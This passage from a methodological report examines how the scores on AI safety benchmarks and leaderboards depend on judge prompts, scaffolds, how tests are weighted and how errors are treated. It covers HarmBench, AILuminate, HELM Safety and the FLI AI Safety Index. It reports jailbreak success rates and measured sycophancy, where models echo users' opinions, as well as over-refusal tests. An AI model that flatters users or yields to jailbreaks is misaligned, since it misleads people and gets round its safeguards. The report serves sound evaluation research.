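Pal's study provides more systematic evidence. One person rechecked about 80 responses from each model, and Pal measured how well this person's labels agreed with the AI judge's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 72B, which had an attack success rate of 12.6% on the requests in templates, and 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which had a rate of 70.8%. Across the 12 models, kappa fell almost in a straight line as the attack success rate rose (correlation −0.96).

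If the rechecked responses were typical, those two values imply that the judge and the person disagreed on about 1 in 80 responses for the large Qwen model and 11 in 80 for the small one. The way kappa is calculated probably doesn't explain its fall, because a judge with constant error rates would tend to have a lower kappa on models that seldom fail, and Pal found the opposite. But kappa does not show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient with the small models.

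Pal therefore tried an extreme assumption, that every incoherent response had wrongly counted as a success. The rates of the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini then averaged about 40%, against about 16% for the large ones, so the gap between small and large models survived. The order among the small models did not. The smallest Qwen model went from the highest rate to the third-highest. (Pal also concludes that Phi-3.5-mini's lead over models of similar size does not survive, but its adjusted rate of 16.2% is still less than half of the next-lowest small model's 36.4%.)

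For very safe models, even rare false positives can make up most of a score. On the plain requests, three of Pal's models had an attack success rate of 1.8%. If the judge's false-positive rate was 1% and its sensitivity 0.9, their true rate was

$$\frac{1.8-1}{90-1}\approx 0.9\%,$$

half the measured one. If the false-positive rate was 1.8%, the true rate could be zero. A judge of similar design had a false-positive rate of about 12% on another set of responses. It cannot have been that high on these models, or they would have scored at least 12%. Analysts therefore can't take a judge's error rates from one test and apply them to another.

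### Rewording the judge's instructions

An AI judge needs written instructions, and evaluators usually write one version and keep it. Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions with the same definition of harm for *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*. The versions differed in whether they told the judge to break each response into separate claims or give a single overall verdict, and in whether they cast the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used all 12 versions to judge the same stored responses from six models to HarmBench's 400 requests.

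| Model | Lowest measured rate | Highest measured rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Changing the judge's instructions moved DeepSeek V3's rate by 24 points and GPT-4.1's by two. For the same responses, the gap between the models was 10 points under one version of the instructions and 32 under another. Most of the movement came from wording alone, since DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20 points among versions with the same structure and the same role for the judge.

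The order of the models was much more stable than their rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every version, and MiniMax M2 had or tied for the lowest. The average Kendall's tau between two versions was 0.89. Tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings, minus the share in opposite orders, so two versions typically differed on one of the 15 pairs. Most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than GLM-5 under some versions and a higher one under others.

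Copyright requests caused much of this. Their measured rate varied by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Since copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's requests, this change moves the overall rate by about ten points. Results from a test without copyright requests would have depended much less on the judge's instructions.

Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which version was most accurate. The judge was also one of the six models being judged. When Zhang spread the versions over three different judges, the average tau fell to 0.74, but the wording and the judge changed together, so the experiment does not isolate the judge's effect.

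Scoring every model by the same rule can still put some models at a disadvantage. For multiple-choice questions, Gringras used a program that looked for the chosen letter in each response. Most models just gave the letter, but Llama 4 tended to discuss the options first, so taking the first letter in the response underrated it. Taking the last letter instead raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models' scores.

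### Six models, four tests, four ways of running them

Gringras's main experiment is the most thorough study of how safety scores depend on test conditions. It tested six leading models from early 2026 on four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench that tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task. The first lets the model use simple tools, and the second has another copy of the model criticise the answer. The third, map-reduce, has the model split the task into parts, solve each separately and combine the results. The analysis includes 60,112 responses.

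The first two scaffolds lowered the overall share of safe responses by less than a point. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. It lowered scores by 19 points on TruthfulQA but raised them on XSTest and OR-Bench. The 7.3-point figure gives every question equal weight. If the four benchmarks had equal weight instead, the drop would be about five points.

The average sycophancy score hardly moved, but the scores of individual models changed a great deal. The table shows the share of responses that did not echo the user's opinion, so higher is better. The first two columns of figures come from 500 multiple-choice questions in the main experiment. The last two come from a smaller experiment, in which the models answered 70 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words.

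| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

With the map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8, so the gap between them shrank from 38 points to 2.4. The scaffold also changed which model came first. But the average over the five models changed by only 0.4 points, so a tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

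This happened partly because splitting the task hid the answer options from most of the calls. When Gringras restored the options in a follow-up on TruthfulQA and BBQ, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered none of its smaller loss. The follow-up also changed the instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of the missing options.

Every model scored higher when it answered in its own words, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining 33 points and GPT-5.2 only three. Gringras points out that GPT-5.2 leads on multiple choice and Claude leads on open-ended answers. But Claude led by 6.5 points on the main experiment's 500 multiple-choice questions, which makes this reversal less certain. A program that extracts letters scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the differences may come partly from the judge.

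The study's overall scores also contain a composition effect, because Gemini 3 Pro's score leaves out sycophancy, by far the hardest benchmark. The service had sent those questions to a different Gemini model, so Gringras excluded the results. When the models answered directly, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall result, with 89.6% safe responses against 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the three benchmarks with results for both models, Claude's figure is about 94%, roughly four points higher than Gemini's.

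### The weights decide the winner

A ranking can depend strongly on the mix of tests. In Conley and Chang's results, the attack success rates on single prompts and in long conversations differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 entries.

| Model | Single prompts | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
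| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

In Cisco's tests, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate on single prompts and the lowest in long conversations, so one test cannot replace the other. Because the two tests used different prompts, the results do not show that longer conversations make Nova safer.

Anyone who wants one number per model has to choose a weight. If $w$ is the weight on long conversations, the combined rates of GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite are

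$$2.74(1-w)+24.68w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 34.05(1-w)+7.89w.$$

| Weight on long conversations | GPT-5.4 | Nova 2 Lite | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 6.9% | 29.1% | GPT-5.4 |
| 50% | 13.7% | 21.0% | GPT-5.4 |
| 75% | 19.2% | 14.4% | Nova 2 Lite |
| 100% | 24.7% | 7.9% | Nova 2 Lite |

The order changes at a weight of about 65%. The first row matches the result of pooling all the attempts, because Cisco made about 2,000 attempts per entry with single prompts and about 470 in conversations. Pooling still weights the tests, in proportion to the number of attempts in each.

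Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower rate than GPT-5.4 on both tests, so no weighting of the two could put GPT-5.4 ahead. A company has good reason to weight single prompts heavily if its chatbot answers one question at a time, and lightly if users talk to it for an hour. Equal weighting, as in HELM Safety's average over benchmarks, also needs a reason.

Benchmarks can differ enormously in size. Shaik and colleagues ran five test suites on 26 small models. SALAD-Bench has 21,318 prompts, AirBench 5,694, HarmBench 400 and Simple Safety Tests 100. The fifth suite, BBQ, scores accuracy instead of harm. If an analyst pooled the prompts from the first four, SALAD-Bench would make up 77% of the pooled score's weight and Simple Safety Tests less than half a percent. If each suite had equal weight, one prompt from Simple Safety Tests would count as much as 213 from SALAD-Bench.

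The models ranked quite differently across the suites. Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, AirBench and BBQ, but Llama 3.2 led on Simple Safety Tests. The two smaller versions of GPT-2 scored better than the larger ones on AirBench, while the Qwen 2.5 models improved with size on BBQ.

Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring, as with Llama 4's letters. A small DeepSeek model scored close to zero on BBQ because it often began with a word such as "Okay" when the scoring program expected a letter. For SALAD-Bench, Shaik and colleagues converted the judge's estimated probability of harm into three grades, with cut-offs set separately for each model. Two responses with the same estimated probability could therefore get different grades if they came from different models. The suites would probably agree more if they all used the same scoring method, though their prompts would still differ.

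### How much of the variation comes from the model?

Researchers sometimes summarise such results by dividing the variation in scores into shares. Gringras reports these shares of eta-squared, the statistic that Failure First used for providers:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark in combination | 1.5% |
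| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

The shares do not quite add up to 100% because of Gemini's missing results. "Everything else" is large because each response is either safe or unsafe. Even if an analyst knew that a model was safe 75% of the time under given conditions, the individual responses would still vary.

The benchmark's share is ten times the model's, mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others. When the models answered directly, 90.8% of their responses were safe on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. This difference in difficulty cancels out when every model takes the same benchmarks, so rankings can still be meaningful. It distorts a comparison only when some models skip a benchmark, as Gemini did.

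For a ranking, the second row matters more. It measures how far the differences between models change from one benchmark to another, and at 1.9% it is slightly larger than the 1.5% for lasting differences between models. Gringras combines these quantities in a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how well the models' average scores would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mbs}}{n_b n_s}}.$$

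Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of the lasting differences between models. The other variances measure how much those differences change with the benchmark ($b$), the scaffold ($s$) or both, and $n_b$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of benchmarks and scaffolds, counting direct answers as a scaffold. The estimate was 0.251, where 1 would mean that the differences carry over perfectly to other benchmarks and scaffolds. With 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, it would rise to about 0.51. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, because the calculation had only five models. Four benchmarks and five models are therefore too few to tell whether an overall safety score is reliable.

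These shares also depend on the details of a study. An early web version of the results, also called *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), gave 19.3% for the benchmark and 8.1% for the model. Gringras later excluded 2,696 responses, including the 2,000 that came from the wrong Gemini model. The share for the model is now less than a fifth of its earlier value, though the exclusions may not explain the whole change.

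Other studies reach very different estimates of how much variation comes from the models and how much from the conditions, and much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to vary. Suppose that three models have average violation rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If one test raises every rate by two points and another lowers it by two, differences between the models account for 94% of the variance in the six scores. If the tests raise and lower the rates by ten points instead, those differences account for only 40%, even though the models and the gaps between them are the same.

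Wind, Nguyen and colleagues gave 34 models 200 radiology questions under six conditions (*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, 2026). One condition included only the question and its answer options, and the other five added background text. The condition explained 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in dangerous errors, while the model's family explained 9% and 8%.

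In two of the six conditions, however, the background text came from clinicians who knew the correct answer. Average accuracy was 94.1% and 92.5% in those two, and between 73.5% and 78.1% in the other four. If the study had included only those four, and the remaining variation had stayed the same, the condition would have explained about 3% of the variation in accuracy instead of 43%. The share explained by model family also leaves out part of the model's effect, because models within a family differ too. Wind and colleagues include the clinicians' text as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, which is a reasonable use of it, but the 43% figure is a poor measure of how much a hospital's realistic choices matter compared with its choice of model.

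In Conley and Chang's results, by contrast, the choice of model mattered far more than the type of attack. They divided the attacks in long conversations into five types, whose average success rates ranged only from 20% to 30%. Within each type, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. One entry, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, did badly against all five types.

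This result depends on which models were selected as much as the medical one depends on which conditions were selected. Across all types of attack, the rates of the 15 entries ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Without Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, the highest rate would be 43.47%, and the variance between entries would fall by about four-fifths.

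## What do published safety leaderboards report?

Many buyers and journalists use a few public leaderboards to learn which models are safe. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs HELM Safety, and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. Two companies also publish leaderboards. Giskard publishes Phare, and Cisco publishes the LLM Security Leaderboard.

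Only the AI Safety Index is designed to grade companies. The others rank or grade models, and readers turn the results into company rankings themselves. In the table below, "not established" marks points that the leaderboards' main public pages do not make clear.

| | HELM Safety | AILuminate (English) | AI Safety Index | Phare | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 81 | 15 systems using 13 models | 9, of which 8 have HELM Safety scores | more than 50 | 107 entries |
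| **Providers** | not established (9 in the first release) | 7 | 9 | 10 named | 15 |
| **Models per provider** | not established (1 to 5 in the first release) | 1 to 4 systems | 1 in each benchmark table | not established | 2 to 20 |
| **Intervals** | not established | none beside the grades, error bands in a technical paper | none | not established | not established for the leaderboard, up to ±2.11 points in a report on 15 entries |
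| **Repeated runs** | apparently one run per model and test | not established | not established, since other organisations ran the tests | not established | not established |
| **Adjustment for size or date** | none | none, but usually a large and a small system per provider | none | none, but trends against release date | none |
| **Dated model versions** | for some | for some | for some | not established | not established |
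| **Item-level data** | every request and response | half of the prompts, responses not established | scores per test, reviewers' grades confidential | about a quarter of the test samples, responses not established | counts per attack technique, responses not established |

None of the five adjusts its scores for size or release date. Stanford CRFM's sister leaderboard, *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports that open-weight models built specially for Arabic did worse than the other groups. It adds that their age may explain this, since the newest family among them was more than a year old.

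AILuminate comes closest to balancing the groups. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says it generally included a large, cutting-edge system and a smaller "value" one from each provider. Six of the seven providers have two models each, so no provider's results come mostly from small models the way Birch's did. But the "large" models range from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters to much smaller ones.

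HELM Safety is the most open of the five. Stanford CRFM publishes every request and response on all HELM leaderboards, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* has done this with the results of 81 models. A public directory from Stanford NLP (2025) appears to hold one run per model and test, which would make it impossible to measure how much scores vary between repeat runs.

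Other leaderboards keep many of their prompts private. Giskard's *Methodology* lists about 4,800 public test samples and 13,500 private ones. MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts per language and another 12,000 for the official test. Private prompts make it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, but they prevent outsiders from checking the results.

### One test separates six companies

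The Winter 2025 AI Safety Index includes a table of HELM Safety results that lists one model from each of eight companies. The Future of Life Institute took the scores from Stanford's leaderboard in November 2025. Stanford had not tested Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so only six companies have scores. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean safer models.

| Model | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Average |
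|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

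Each of the five tests has equal weight in the average, so HarmBench accounts for $0.58/5=0.116$ of the 0.144 gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4, or about 81%.

HarmBench also largely determines the order of the models. In total score on the other four tests, the best models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are only 0.14 ahead of the worst (Grok-4), so any model that leads another by more than 0.14 on HarmBench must have the better average. The HarmBench scores therefore separate the six models into three pairs: GPT-5 and Claude, Gemini and Llama, and R1 and Grok-4. The other tests can change the order only within a pair, and they do so only in the second, where they put Gemini just ahead of Llama.

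The other four tests happen to give nearly the same order, with GPT-5 and Claude tied for first. But the averages on those tests alone all lie between 0.948 and 0.983, so a reader has little reason to call any of the six companies much safer than another.

The HarmBench scores in HELM Safety are closer to a violation rate (inverted, so that higher is better) than to an attack success rate. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, HELM Safety sends each harmful request directly, while the original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. The index describes HarmBench as a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which makes the scores easy to misread.

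Altering the requests can change how models rank. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on plain requests and on versions altered by an automated attack. Scores were an average of 25.9% lower on the altered versions. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second.

Zhang found that HarmBench scores also depend on the judge's instructions. HELM Safety uses GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, and their developers, OpenAI and Meta, both appear in the ranking. Kaiyom and colleagues had a good reason to choose these judges, because the alternatives sometimes refused to grade harmful responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict on only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench responses. An evaluator who dropped the ungraded responses would have made that model look safer than it was.

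Some of the tests are also too easy to separate the best models, a problem Kaiyom and colleagues warned of in 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks HarmBench, Anthropic Red Team, XSTest and Simple Safety Tests as saturated.

A company's result can also depend on which of its models Stanford tested. The index's other Stanford table reports results on the AIR-Bench benchmark. In that table, the Future of Life Institute (2025) could include Z.ai and Alibaba only through different models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 235B.

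### What changed in summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, including Mistral for the first time. It still has one model per company. Z.ai and Alibaba now have HELM Safety scores, while Meta's new model, Muse Spark, has none. The last column below shows each average without BBQ, the test of social bias.

| Model | HarmBench | BBQ | XSTest | Published average | Average without BBQ |
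|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

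BBQ scores now range from 0.00 to 1.00, so HarmBench no longer determines the ranking almost by itself. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33, well above Gemini's 0.00 and Mistral's 0.14. The scoring program counts only exact matches and probably failed to recognise many of these models' answers. Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, especially for Gemini, whose predecessor scored 0.96.

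Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches its scores only if BBQ is left out. Averaging all five tests would give 0.70 and put Gemini seventh of eight. Mistral's average does include its BBQ score of 0.14. Leaving BBQ out for every model would move Gemini from a tie for fourth place to sixth and put Mistral ahead of GLM.

BBQ also distorts the comparison between the two editions. DeepSeek's average fell from 0.87 to 0.80, although its HarmBench score rose from 0.47 to 0.68. Its BBQ score fell from 0.97 to 0.49, which more than cancelled the improvement.

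In another table in the index, the order of two models reverses when only the tests both took are counted. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, averages scores on six tests, and lower scores are better. Qwen averages 56.3 and DeepSeek averages 60.2, but Qwen has no result for a test of attacks on AI agents, on which DeepSeek scored 90.9. On the other five tests, DeepSeek averages 54.1, better than Qwen's 56.3.

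In the AIR-Bench table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in each of the four risk categories, but its published average is 0.77. No weighted average of the four scores could be that low, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or covers something different.

These problems may have had little effect on the companies' final grades. HELM Safety is one of nine indicators in the index's domain for current harms, which is one of six domains. If the domains were weighted equally, and so were the indicators within each domain, HELM Safety would count for $\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{6}$, or about 2%, of the overall grade. Alibaba's model had the best HELM Safety average, yet the company received a D− overall.

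Unlike the other leaderboards, the index assesses company practices directly, including safety frameworks, outside testing and whistleblower protection, so it is better suited to comparing how much care companies take. Seven experts grade the companies, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot measure how much the experts disagreed or tell which evidence influenced their grades.

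Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. The summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect a change in its practice, the new indicators or the new reviewer. The institute kept the other 35 indicators so that readers could follow trends, but because reviewers grade whole domains, nobody can recalculate the grades to exclude the new indicators.

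According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The institute had collected HELM's scores the day before. Later editions of this report will need another source for results on new models.

### Grades relative to other models

AILuminate gives grades instead of ranks. As *AILuminate* (2025) explains, the score $S$ is the percentage of responses that the evaluator judges to be violations. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

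$$S^*=\frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}.$$

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | no more than 0.1% violations, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | $S^*$ up to 0.5 |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 to 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more |

MLCommons finds the two open-weight models with the fewest violations among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. This guarantees that at least two small open models earn a Good or better. A very large model also gets a Good for matching a small one, which is a low standard for judging a large developer's safety work if larger models tend to be safer.

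The grades depend on the choice of the second-best model as the reference. Gemma 2 9B, one of the small open models, received a Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. If MLCommons had used Gemma's rate as the reference, a model at the current reference rate would have had at least twice the new reference rate and earned no better than a Fair.

A model's grade can change when the reference changes, even if the model stays the same. A model with a violation rate of 2.4% earns a Good if the reference is 2% but a Fair if the reference is 1%. MLCommons intends this, so that standards rise as small models improve, but grades from different years cannot be compared without the underlying percentages.

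A Good grade also doesn't always mean few violations. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test with adversarial prompts, uses the same scale, and its thresholds imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system could give violating responses to anywhere from 7.7% to 23.1% of the prompts and still get a Good. Of the 39 systems tested, 35 received a lower grade under attack than without it. MLCommons removes system names from the results of all benchmarks in development, so readers can't use these results to compare providers.

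Filters also affected grades in the main benchmark's English results. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each appear twice, and both earned a Good with an output filter and a Fair without one. A comparison of Mistral with another provider therefore depends on which version the reader counts. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists complete systems and bare models separately.

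The French edition also names three systems, one each from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Only three systems have published grades, the same number as were left out for this reason. The selection was therefore not random, though readers can't tell from the list how the missing systems would have done.

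Cisco's leaderboard uses fixed bands. Sambamoorthy and colleagues call a combined score of at least 85% Excellent, 70% to 84% Good, 50% to 69% Fair and anything lower Poor. These bands do not move when other models improve, but they can hide large differences between the two halves of the score. By this formula, the rates that Conley and Chang report for Gemini 3 Pro would give

$$\frac{81.90+26.65}{2}\approx 54.3\%.$$

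That is a Fair, for a model that resisted 82% of single prompts and 27% of attacks in conversation.

Small differences near a cut-off can also look important. GPT-5.2 would score 85.9%, just inside the Excellent range. Even if all its responses were independent, the margin of error would be about two points, so its true score could be in the Good range.

### How much of AILuminate's uncertainty comes from the judge?

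MLCommons considers evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty it has observed. It designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so the evaluator flags many safe responses. The *AILuminate* paper warns that the error band around one result can span several grades, but argues that the reference system has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades.

This is only partly right. Suppose, for every model, the evaluator catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of safe responses (both figures are invented).

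| | True violation rate | True $S^*$ | Measured rate | Measured $S^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer model | 0.5% | 0.25 (Very Good) | 3.5% | 0.71 (Good) |
| Reference | 2% | 1 | 4.8% | 1 |
| Less safe model | 8% | 4 (Poor) | 10.4% | 2.14 (Fair) |

Dividing by the reference keeps the models in the right order, but false alarms pull every ratio towards 1, so the safest models look less safe than they are and the worst look safer. Dividing also does not correct for any tendency of the evaluator to make more false alarms on one provider's style of response than on another's.

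*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in an AILuminate score to the choice of AI judge. Messing, who works at New York University and MLCommons, sent 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts to four models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek Chat 3.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Three AI judges then rated the 141 usable responses under varying instruction wordings and temperatures.

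| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Responses within a category of harm differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three sources that involve the judge add up to 73%, and the share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Averaging over three judges and three wordings, instead of using one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

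These figures do not describe the official grades, for which MLCommons used a tuned ensemble of evaluators in version 1.0 and, since version 1.2, an evaluator it trained itself. With 12,000 prompts, the judge's share would probably be even higher. More responses average out the differences between responses and the disagreements about particular ones, but they do not change a judge's general strictness. With 85 times as many responses and the same judges, these two sources would almost vanish, and strictness would account for at least 70% of what remained.

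The 43.8% is also weak evidence about rankings, since equal strictness with all four models would not change their order. Unusual strictness with one model could change it, but Messing's analysis does not separate that from other disagreements about particular responses. The result is a strong reason to distrust the exact violation rate, but a weaker reason to distrust the order of the models.

### Why leaderboards keep their results simple

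The organisations behind these leaderboards deliberately chose simple results. The single grade in *AILuminate* is meant to help people without technical training answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system. The Future of Life Institute intends its index for both specialists and general readers. Kaiyom and colleagues wanted a shared standard because a survey had found that developers of leading models were using only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018.

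A clear grade may well help a buyer choose between two systems more than a page of regression results would. Grades also help keep readers from making too much of tiny differences in rank, at least when the systems' scores aren't near a cut-off.

Leaderboard publishers acknowledge the limits of their results. Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety cannot show that a model is safe. MLCommons makes the same point about AILuminate, where a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. The Future of Life Institute treats benchmark results as a lower bound and says they probably understate real harm. Cisco tells users to make their own assessment. Cisco and MLCommons both warn that some services may include filters that others lack.

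Most of these warnings concern what a test covers or how its operators ran it. They do little to stop readers from averaging the scores of a provider's models and comparing the result with a competitor's average. Stanford's remark about the age of the Arabic models is a rare exception, but it appears on a leaderboard that doesn't measure safety.

### What better statistics would fix

Researchers have published advice on reporting test results more carefully. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarises a paper by Evan Miller, recommends publishing standard errors, allowing for groups of related questions, sampling several responses per question, comparing models question by question, and working out in advance how many questions a test needs.

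Comparing models question by question helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. If two models have similar rates $p$, and their results on $n$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models' question-by-question scores on popular tests. With a correlation of 0.5 and HarmBench's 400 requests, the standard error of the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Llama 4 Maverick's scores would be about 0.024, more than twice the 0.01 gap between them. Detecting a true gap of 0.01 with 80% probability would take about 18,000 requests. HELM Safety publishes the responses needed for such calculations, so anyone could add the results to its table.

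NIST's guidance from February 2026 replaces simple averages with a mixed-effects model. In its most basic form, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ gives a good response to question $j$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-b_j,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's general level and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. As NIST's *New Report* explains, this approach often gives more precise estimates for the wider population of questions, and it can reveal questions that may be faulty. It relies on more assumptions than an average does, though some of them can be checked. NIST demonstrated it with 22 models on three capability benchmarks.

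Stanford AIMS Lab has fitted a model of this kind to HELM Safety's HarmBench results. It left out a fifth of the 32,400 responses and used the rest to predict whether those were safe. When one safe and one unsafe response from the left-out set were compared, the safe one had the higher predicted probability of being safe 92% of the time. A single scale therefore describes these 81 models quite well. But $\theta_i$ reflects everything that makes a model do well on HarmBench, whether safety training, size or a filter, so a provider's average $\theta$ has the same composition problem as its average score.

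*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) examines the claim that the model in first place is the best. Its method repeatedly resamples the original prompts, using the same sample for every model, and measures how much the differences from the best model vary. It then reports every model that could plausibly be the best. On data designed to resemble the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reported winner was really the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models.

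A safety leaderboard that publishes results for each prompt could adopt this method immediately. This would be more honest than naming a single first place, but the method accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts, not for a judge's bias towards one model.

Evaluation Cards address missing information rather than random error. Reuel and colleagues combine records of test runs with facts about the benchmark and the model. The cards give the test, subset and scoring rule for each score, and flag missing settings and discrepancies between sources. Such a record would have made it much easier to notice that Gemini's HELM Safety average left out BBQ.

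Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as temperature. When two or more organisations had reported results for the same combination, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. Evaluation Cards can reveal such a disagreement, but not which figure is right.

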